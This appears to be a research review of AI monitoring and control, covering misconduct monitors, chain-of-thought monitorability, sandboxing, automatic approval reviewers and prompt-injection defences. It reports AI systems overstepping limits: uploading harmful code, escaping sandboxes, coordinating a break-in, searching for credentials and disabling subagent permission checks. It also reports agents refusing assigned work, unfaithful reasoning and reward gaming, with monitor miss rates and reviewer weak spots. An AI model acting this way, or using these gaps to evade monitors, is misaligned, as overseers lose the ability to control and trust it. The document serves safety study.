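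Distillation is on the list partly for commercial reasons, since copying helps Anthropic's competitors. It is also hard to catch with a classifier that reads one exchange at a time, because the copiers' prompts looked suspicious mainly when many were seen together.

Providers rely less on blocking classifiers for scams, influence operations and harassment, though they do use them against spam and some other everyday abuse. A single message from a fake dating profile may read like ordinary flirtation, since its harm depends on deception and on how many people receive it. A classifier strict enough to stop such messages would also block many sincere ones, and each message it missed would do much less damage than a recipe for a weapon.

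Classifiers built to detect dangerous subjects also offer little protection against misaligned agents, as the earlier database example shows. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could write a constitution that covers misalignment, but none of the tests described here included one.

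## Models that monitor other models

Developers usually try to catch misconduct by agents with a monitor, a second language model that reads the agent's transcript and judges whether anything in it looks wrong.

### How a monitor works

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by what part of the transcript it reads, when it gives a judgement, and how it scores what it reads. A developer could show the monitor the full log, including the agent's reasoning, or only the latest command.

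The developer also has to write the monitor's instructions. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one prompt that tells the monitor to audit a student's reasoning and response and answer only whether they contain misbehaviour. A second prompt also requires exact quotes as evidence and a rating of each problem's severity.

A numerical score is more flexible than a yes or no because the provider can change the threshold for flagging later. Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested write a few sentences of reasoning and then a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The same model can give the same text different scores, so for most models the researchers ran each check five times and averaged the results. Scores of 6, 7, 9, 7 and 8, for example, average 7.4, which produces a flag at a threshold of 7 but not at 8.

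Judging each step separately is cheap, but the monitor forgets everything that came before. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every step can connect events, at a much higher price. If a conversation has $N$ messages of equal length, the first monitor reads $N$ messages in total and the second reads

$$1 + 2 + \dots + N = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each new message reads 2,628 messages over a 72-message conversation instead of 72, or about 36 times as much text. The difference is usually smaller in practice because a monitor can skip some steps. Reading the whole session once at the end takes even less compute, but the agent has finished by then.

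### Ordinary misconduct and inexpensive monitors

AutoMonitor-Bench contains 3,010 examples, arranged in pairs. Both examples in a pair respond to the same task, but only one contains misconduct. Some of the misconduct is plain, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request. Some is sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one. The rest is specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the task properly.

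To make the sycophancy examples, the researchers asked a model each question with and without a misleading hint. They kept only the cases where it answered correctly without the hint and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. This excluded ordinary mistakes. For specification gaming, they kept a case only if two reviewers agreed that the model was exploiting the loophole.

Yang and colleagues tested 22 models, mostly ones that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, because a provider has to run a monitor constantly. The share of misconduct the models missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. The results for four of the models show how much the instructions matter.

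| Monitor | Missed, yes-or-no prompt | False alarms, yes-or-no prompt | Missed, evidence prompt | False alarms, evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |

The evidence prompt instructed the monitor to be conservative and not to speculate, yet false alarms rose for three of the four models. The researchers suspect that a monitor required to supply quotes overinterprets the passages it can quote. Asking for evidence helped least with detecting sycophancy, which may be spread through a long chain of reasoning with no single line that reveals it.

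These false-alarm rates would be unworkable on live traffic. If one task in 1,000 involved misconduct, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the yes-or-no prompt would flag about 420 harmless tasks for every harmful one it caught. Real traffic should be easier to monitor, because many of the benchmark's harmless examples come from situations designed to tempt a model into misconduct. Some labels are also debatable. For harmful requests, the researchers labeled the answer that human raters preferred out of two as harmless, but it may only have been the less bad one. Most of the monitors are models from 2025, well behind the best available now.

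The training results are probably more durable. After the researchers trained a small monitor, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on such examples fell from 59% to zero, with few false alarms. But it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Even after training on the full collection of 153,581 examples, the model missed 70% of one set of specification gaming cases, up from 49% before any training. A larger model showed the same pattern. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor trained on known misconduct will recognise a new kind.

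Teaching a model to spot misconduct can also accidentally teach it to misbehave. According to the investor news service Webull, Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its training data caused Claude Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours that it was only supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic said it caught and fixed the problem during training.

### How much history a monitor needs

Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts of agents working over many steps, because single answers do not test a monitor's memory. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. In others, an agent comes across a prompt injection and either obeys it or ignores it and finishes the user's task.

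The researchers also asked whether a flag came at a useful time. For each harmful transcript, they marked a window that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message example, the window runs from message 25, when the agent agrees to send an email meant to steal employees' passwords, to message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. The window excludes the first message, when there was no basis for a flag yet, and the last, when a flag would have come too late.

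The table gives results for monitors built on Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, when they could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split-up projects flagged | Flagged within the window | Obeyed injections flagged | Flagged within the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message; the action in it | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole history; the intent behind the tasks | 96% | 17% | Could not meet the limit | – |
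| Whole history; the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes picked from the history by a first model call | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Memory helped with the split-up projects. But the monitor that looked for bad intent anywhere in the conversation was nearly useless against prompt injections, flagging 63% of harmless transcripts even at its strictest threshold. The attacker's instruction appears in the transcript whether or not the agent obeys it, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction cannot tell whether the agent obeyed. Asking the monitor about the agent's latest action solved this without giving it any new information.

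Most of the badly timed flags on split-up projects were early. An early flag can still prevent the harm, so these flags are less of a failure than they appear from the window figures, but the monitor may also stop work that looks the same as an honest user's. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found that many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful had appeared.

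Monitors also had trouble recognising when an agent had behaved correctly. The researchers replaced the first harmful step in harmful transcripts with a refusal. On most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these edited transcripts. A provider using such a monitor would regularly send its reviewers cases in which the agent had refused.

Smaller, cheaper models can do some of this work. On split-up projects, a monitor with 2 billion parameters performed well when it could read the whole history. On injections, the action-judging monitor scored a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one 98% of the time with a 27-billion-parameter model, but 81% of the time with the smallest model.

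The comparison between designs is more reliable than the exact rates. A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' new messages and the simulated tool results. It was also the monitor for the results in the table, although the researchers tested other monitors too. They chose the best thresholds after seeing the results. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the share of split-up projects flagged within the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

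### Messages that are harmful only together

The same problem is harder when several agents work together, because each may contribute something innocuous. During OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their break-in at Hugging Face. An independent investigation identified about 1,200 communicating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

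*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) studied this on a much smaller scale. Chidichimo generated 2,520 conversations of 10, 30 or 50 messages and planted messages in each that supported a prohibited action, such as turning off a system's monitoring. In some conversations, one planted message was enough to support the action. In others, several had to be present together, or several made the same point, so removing one changed nothing.

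The frontier models received the full conversation and the prohibited action, and had to name every message that supported that action. GPT-6 Astra identified the exact planted group in 2,516 of the 2,520 conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on all 1,779 that it answered, but refused the other 741. In the conversations that qualified for a retest, removing the messages Astra had selected reduced the rate at which the deciding agent broke the rule from 93% to 3%.

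Astra's near-perfect result shows that it can explain a violation once someone has pointed it out, but noticing one is harder. In a separate test, Chidichimo gave the models the policy and the conversation without implying that anything was wrong, and asked how likely the messages were to lead to a violation. Astra gave a probability of at least 50% for only 66% of the harmful conversations, compared with 95% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Neither model raised a false alarm on decoys where the facts did not connect, for example because the logs went to one system and the maintenance notice concerned another.

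Chidichimo also let agents write their own messages in two simulated workplaces and examined 4,200 of their decisions. When Astra and Gemini could see the action an agent had taken, about 98% of their flags were correct. When they had to predict the violation beforehand, only 72% of Astra's flags and 74% of Gemini's were correct. Waiting for the action makes a monitor's flags more accurate but leaves less time to stop the violation.

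Thresholds did not always carry over to new conditions. Chidichimo set each model's threshold for advance warnings on episodes where the agents had no special reason to misbehave, then applied it to episodes with incentives or pressure. Gemini caught 66% of the violations and Astra caught 1%. Astra's figure is very uncertain (95% interval 1% to 72%), which is itself a problem for anyone who has to choose a threshold using traffic without such incentives or pressure.

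### When the monitor refuses

Fable's 741 refusals are a coverage gap, because the transcripts it refused to assess went unexamined. Its recall was 100% on the transcripts it assessed, but its coverage was about 71%, so it found the planted messages in about 71% of all conversations. Astra found them in 99.8%. Counting only the answered cases would make Fable look like the better monitor.

A provider could treat every refusal as a flag, and in one of Chidichimo's tests this would have worked well. When Fable assessed the 4,200 decisions with the action visible, it refused 111 times, and 103 of those cases were real violations. Ignoring the refusals would have meant missing these cases, which made up a fifth of all the violations. Counting the refusals as flags gave a precision of 97%.

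The same rule of counting refusals as flags would have failed on the planted conversations, raising false alarms on most of the decoys. When Chidichimo asked how likely a violation was, Fable refused to answer for 70% of the harmful conversations and 63% of the decoys. If refusals had counted as passes instead, Fable would have caught only about 7% of the harmful conversations, because it gave low probabilities to most of the ones it did answer. A provider would need to test the monitor on material like its own to know which rule to use.

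The usual remedy would be to pass refused transcripts to another model or a person, but someone has to notice the refusals first. Webull reports that, in another case Anthropic disclosed, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task and the people running them found out only through a manual review three days later. Monitors are especially prone to this problem because their job is to read suspicious material. Hugging Face's security team ran into the same problem when it tried to analyse its attack logs.

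### Why the chain of thought helps

A coding agent that disables a test might be making a sensible correction or hiding a bug. If the agent has written in its chain of thought that it can't fix the bug and will skip the test, a monitor that reads the reasoning can tell the difference. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2025, using GPT-4o to check reasoning models' work for signs of cheating on coding tasks, including deliberately skipped tests.

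Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, distinguishes two reasons a model might do so: a need to reason in text and a tendency to. On a hard task, a model may have to write out intermediate steps because it cannot do all the work internally, so hiding them would make it less capable. On an easier task, it could manage without them and writes them down only out of habit, which further training might change.

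Even when a model's written reasoning is available, it may not describe what is driving the model's behavior. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats oversight as having two links, one from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning and one from that reasoning to the monitor. Faithfulness is whether the reasoning reflects the computation, and monitorability is whether someone reading the reasoning can detect misconduct. Good results on one do not guarantee good results on the other.

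An incident involving Claude Mythos 5 shows why the first link matters. The model put great effort into uploading harmful code to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. It repeatedly stated in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was not, and found that the model's actions were consistent with knowing it was on the real internet. When the company edited the transcript to make this clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. A monitor that accepted this reasoning might have dismissed the upload as part of an exercise. The upload itself was visible, which is a reason for monitors to check a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

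A model could also reason without writing much. Some experimental models do part of their reasoning in latent space, the numbers passed between internal steps, which people can't read as text. This limits what a monitor can learn even if nobody has trained the model to hide anything. According to press coverage cited in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), reports that Astra used a new, more efficient architecture alarmed safety experts in September 2026, who feared it would make models harder to control. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the chain of thought, so it would miss any reasoning that moved out of the text. Researchers have since begun to study monitorability in looped models, for example in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026). These models pass text through the same layers several times, so they can do more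 work before writing each word.

### Measuring whether reasoning can be monitored

If monitorability can decline as developers change their models, developers need a way to track it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a simple method in which a language model rates a chain of thought on two qualities. One is legibility, or whether a person could follow the reasoning, and the other is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer.

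Emmons and colleagues checked the method by deliberately damaging some chains of thought, then applied it to several frontier models on difficult problems. The models scored highly, which is encouraging about how they reason by default. But a clear and complete solution to a maths problem does not show what the same model would write while misbehaving. The researchers present the method as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

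A more direct approach is to collect cases in which a model is known to have misbehaved and count how many a monitor can catch by reading the model's reasoning. Developers can then compare the result with that of a monitor that sees only the model's actions. If the two perform equally well, the reasoning adds nothing on those tasks. *Monitoring Monitorability*, published by OpenAI researchers in December 2025, examines how to measure monitorability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described early work on its monitorability tests in January 2026.

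A good score may not hold outside the conditions of the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that faithfulness changes with where and how hints about the answer someone wants appear. An agent might meet such a hint in a user's message, a file or a web page, so a developer who tested only one of these could misjudge the model's faithfulness in the others.

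### When graders could see the reasoning

Training can also make a model's chain of thought less reliable for monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers who want to rely on the chain of thought try to keep it hidden from the grader. If the grader sees it, the model may earn higher scores for reasoning that looks good, and could learn to stop writing down bad plans without giving them up.

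Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the training signal more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, discusses Claude Mythos Preview, whose reasoning was exposed in about 8% of episodes, or individual attempts at a task. Redwood counted this as at least the second independent incident. It argued that the error significantly reduced confidence in the model's reasoning as a guide to its intentions, and that a company whose processes allow such errors to recur will be in trouble when its models are more powerful.

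Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a further case, in which reasoning leaked into the calculation of rewards in an estimated 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Webull. Anthropic described that figure as a lower bound and said new controls aimed to bring the rate below 0.1%. Because 2.7% is a lower bound, the real rate could be closer to the earlier 8%.

It is unclear how much damage this did. The effect depends on what the graders rewarded as well as how often they saw the reasoning. If they mostly checked whether an answer was correct, the model may have had little pressure to hide anything. If they marked down attempts that looked suspicious, even a small share of episodes could have taught the model to hide suspicious reasoning.

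The newsletter Natural20 reports that in cases where Mythos Preview continued work that compromised research, Anthropic found the model's outputs unfaithful to its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research reports that the error that exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning also affected the two older models, so the error alone may not explain the gap. If the reasoning is honest and only the output misleads, a monitor can catch the deception by reading both, but not by reading the output alone.

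Anthropic's own safety argument depends on models' written reasoning remaining informative, and exposing that reasoning to graders is one of the things most likely to make it less so. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic argues in its August report that current models are unlikely to be able to do serious harm covertly, partly because they are bad at keeping things out of their reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but is sceptical of the evidence, which comes from tests that a model might recognise.

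### How oversight could get worse

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on these pressures. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities, and reviewed the research literature. The report covers how people audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards.

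In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI judges that existing techniques "largely work well for today's AI systems". Taylor, the lead author, put it less formally: "Not great, not terrible". Taylor thinks people can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, but have much more trouble when the model is unaware of its own flaw, such as a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off.

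The institute considers the chain of thought the most informative signal for monitoring at present. Monitoring only a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight, and works best when an action is obviously harmful, such as deleting a customer database. It works less well when a model quietly chooses a weaker experiment in a research project, because a well-behaved model might have chosen the same one.

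Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. Some would make reasoning less readable, through changes in training or a move to latent reasoning. Others involve changes to how models store memories. Today's systems mostly store notes as text, which a monitor can read, but future ones might store them as lists of numbers or keep updating their parameters between sessions. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. The institute warns that these changes could compound, and that some could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure the properties their oversight relies on.

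The report rates the likelihood and severity of the most serious of these problems, but only up to the point when AI fully automates AI research. A rating of "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem becomes as severe as stated. These ratings are judgements, and the experts disagreed on some of the most important questions, including whether latent reasoning will replace reasoning in text and how far developers can rely on monitoring models' actions.

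The positive half of the assessment is also a judgement, unsupported by an overall recall figure. It is compatible with the poor results in AutoMonitor-Bench because the institute was considering several techniques used together, whereas the benchmark tested single, mostly inexpensive models on misconduct that was often subtle. But companies have published little that shows how well their full systems work. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had to be corrected within days to make clear that testers had attacked one key component of the company's monitoring system, not the whole system.

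The warnings have come to look more pressing since May. Within four months, Anthropic disclosed the leaks in the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and reports about Astra's architecture suggested that the reasoning of a widely used model might become less readable. The institute recommends that developers keep their most informative signals out of training, preserve reasoning and memory in text where possible, and state which properties their safety arguments depend on. It also wants more work on methods that read a model's internal activity, such as probes. Some are already in use, but the institute does not consider them mature enough to make up for the loss of readable reasoning.

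## Permissions, approvals and isolation for agents

A monitor may miss an agent's misconduct or flag it too late, so developers also limit what the agent can do. They set some limits in advance, such as which files the agent may change, and enforce others as the agent works by having a person or a second model decide whether each command may run.

### One bug fix and its limits

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice and fix the problem. The agent has to read the code, run it, perhaps install a package, and submit the change.

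The developer could put the agent on an isolated machine, such as a temporary virtual computer with a copy of the code and a database of invented customers. If the agent wipes that database, the developer can start again with a new copy. A sandbox on the developer's own computer is quicker to set up. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI describe the default in Codex, which lets the agent read files, edit one designated folder and run commands there, but gives it no network access.

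Without a network, the agent can't download the package. The developer might open access only to the site that hosts packages, which makes it harder for the agent to send code or data elsewhere. But the agent may still be able to send them out through an approved site. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful code to PyPI, a site that many coding agents need.

To submit the fix, the agent needs a credential, such as a token that lets it write to the shop's code repository. A scoped credential allows only particular actions, such as changing a single branch. An agent that misunderstood the job could not use that credential to issue refunds or alter the live shop. This protection fails if the agent can find broader credentials on the same machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other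 tokens.

The developer could also approve actions one at a time. By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A fix like this one could easily produce fifty approval prompts.

In automatic review, a second model makes those decisions. Suppose the agent finishes the fix and tries to release it to the live shop. A pre-release check fails, and the agent tries again with an option that skips the check. The developer never mentioned releasing anything, so the reviewer should block the command.

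Isolation does not depend on anyone's judgement of a command, but it works only if the agent cannot get out. It failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose. In a test discussed in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.2, was less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

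Isolation also takes work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new tool, and many useful tasks require access to something outside the isolated environment. How well it works in practice therefore depends heavily on who approves the exceptions.

### How people answer approval prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude presented a plan for approval instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time.

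Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and OpenAI counts that as a good result. Better evidence of carelessness comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The share of testers who rejected the command fell from about 17% when it appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

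The testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers may be more careful at work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive, although they didn't know what the evaluation was about.

Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had set rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users automatically allowed every command beginning with "python".

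Users also approve fewer actions manually as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Claude Code did not yet have automatic review, so nothing replaced the missing approvals. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the period from when Claude starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for newer users. Some users were evidently watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong, which may be a better use of their time than approving every command.

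Most unattended runs were short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened slightly as many new users arrived. Runs have probably become longer since. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under automatic review than under the old default.

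Outside Claude Code, Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls made through its API. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these estimates from limited context, so they are rough. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve every step of a long task.

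### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Auto mode, the automatic review system in Claude Code, became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. File reads and searches skip review because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skip it because the developer can undo them using version control. Auto mode reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It also suspends the user's broadest "always allow" rules, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip review.

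The reviewer is a cascade, like the misuse classifiers described earlier. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Unlike a chain-of-thought monitor, it never sees the agent's reasoning. Anthropic removed the agent's own words so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into approving a bad command, and removed tool results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. In tests, putting this text back made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. But without it, the reviewer lacks some useful context. For instance, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

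By default, the reviewer treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. When the reviewer blocks something, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user. In one case inside Anthropic, the reviewer stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

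### What the 52 cases show

Anthropic published error rates for the first pass alone and for both passes together.

| Test set | Error counted | First pass | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

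The second pass removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through a good many dangerous actions that the first pass would have stopped. Even a 0.4% false-positive rate adds up over a long job. If an agent took 300 harmless actions and each had an independent 0.4% chance of a block, the chance of at least one block would be

$$1-(1-0.004)^{300} \approx 70\%$$

This is tolerable because a mistaken block usually costs the agent one more attempt and doesn't end the session.

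The 17% miss rate is much less certain. It represents about nine missed actions out of 52, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first pass and to choose what the reviewer would read, so the miss rate may be somewhat higher on new cases.

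In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no fix that was worth its side effects.

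Since March, Anthropic has changed the reviewer in response to synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The main change was to give the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository is public. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen. These were deliberate attacks, so the result does not show whether the reviewer got better at recognising overreach by a well-meaning agent.

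An outside stress test of auto mode got much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* describes 128 scenarios that varied how many objects a request could affect and how risky the setting was. Claude Opus judged the agent's 253 actions, with human checks. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Some of the misses occurred because only 160 of the 253 actions were of a kind that goes to the reviewer, but even among those 160, auto mode missed 70% of the overreach. BestHub says this does not contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, and the cases were very different, since Anthropic's came from its own employees' ordinary work. The two results suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of task, so a company should not assume that 17% applies to its own agents.

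### OpenAI's reviewer

In Codex, the sandbox handles most actions without a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

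The reviewer denied 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This is OpenAI's closest equivalent to Anthropic's 0.4%, although some of the users' approvals may have been mistakes. The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach. This is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but invented cases can be easier to recognise than real ones, and the companies tested different kinds of action. The reviewer also denied 99.3% of actions prompted by injected instructions in three attack categories. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%, though they often agreed that the missed cases were not serious.

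According to OpenAI, automatic review in Codex only changes who decides on requests that already need approval, without enlarging the sandbox or granting network access. It therefore misses harm done inside the sandbox, a limit that OpenAI's *Auto-review* acknowledges. In the bug fix, an agent could add a security flaw to the shop's code without asking to cross any boundary. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, so they recommend monitoring the chain of thought as well.

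### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

The prompt injections described earlier are called indirect because they reach the agent through outside material, such as emails, documents and code repositories (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They work because a language model receives this material in the same stream of text as its user's request and has no completely reliable way to tell instructions from data.

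Newer models are harder to fool. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts in response to the defence, succeeded 0.41% of the time on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports a further improvement in the Fable 5.1 system card in September. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that it resisted 99.99% of direct ones.

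The two companies used different tests, so these rates cannot be used to judge whose model is safer. Even small rates can matter for an agent that reads many pages. If an agent encountered 50 injections and each had an independent 2.9% chance of working, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 77%. At 0.41% per injection, it is about 19%.

To compare models on the same attacks, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times against each model. Anthropic published the results in August.

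| Attacks that succeeded | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

OpenAI's reviewer cut the success rate by about 70%. The Claude models failed so rarely without the reviewer that the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode adds. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

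A score of zero does not mean that auto mode is secure. In September the security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Willison (2026) calls one of the most credible researchers in the field, reported an attack on auto mode with Claude Opus 5 and put its success rate at 80%. Testing a fixed set of attacks, even with 720 attempts, cannot rule out an attack that someone finds by studying one particular defence. Isolation and scoped credentials help most against such attacks, because an attacker who takes control of an agent cannot make it leak secrets it does not hold.

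### Autonomy against control

The argument for automatic review is that people become less attentive over time. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer's block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the reviewer missed, so prompting them as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Also, if auto mode sessions are flagged more often for trivial reasons, a smaller share of the flagged sessions will contain serious harm even if auto mode is no safer.

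An agent that stops less often may also do more, and therefore get more chances to cause harm. In the experiment, people missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11%. At those rates, the number of dangerous actions attempted would have to rise by a factor of

$$\frac{86.4}{11.0} \approx 7.9$$

before auto mode let more of them through in total. Actual use seems to have grown far less than that. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes. But if auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions, as in the stress test, a rise of only 7% would cancel the benefit.

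Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action attentively. That person knows what they meant to authorise, and misjudging this is the most common error of Claude Code's automated reviewer. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes overstated users' permission and, very rarely, started subagents (helper agents) with permission checks disabled. The reviewer checks work when an agent delegates it and again when the subagent returns it, but these checks only help if the agent cannot turn them off.

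Automatic review is therefore most useful when it saves people's attention for the decisions that need it. Users who approve 97% of individual commands reject 39% of plans, so they can clearly refuse requests when these are worth reading. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The developer of the online shop could let the agent edit and test freely on its isolated copy and have an automatic reviewer handle requests for network access. The developer would keep the credential that releases the fix to customers.

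## Human review and response to alerts

Automatic systems can block an answer or pause an agent, but people usually make the larger decisions, such as whether to ban an account, call the police or shut down an experiment. These reviewers can read only a limited number of flags, and they may read one too late or misjudge it.

### How many flags people can read

Suppose a chat service handles 100 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful conversations. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A classifier with 90% recall flags 900 of them. Even with a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, it also flags about 100,000 harmless conversations, so its precision is

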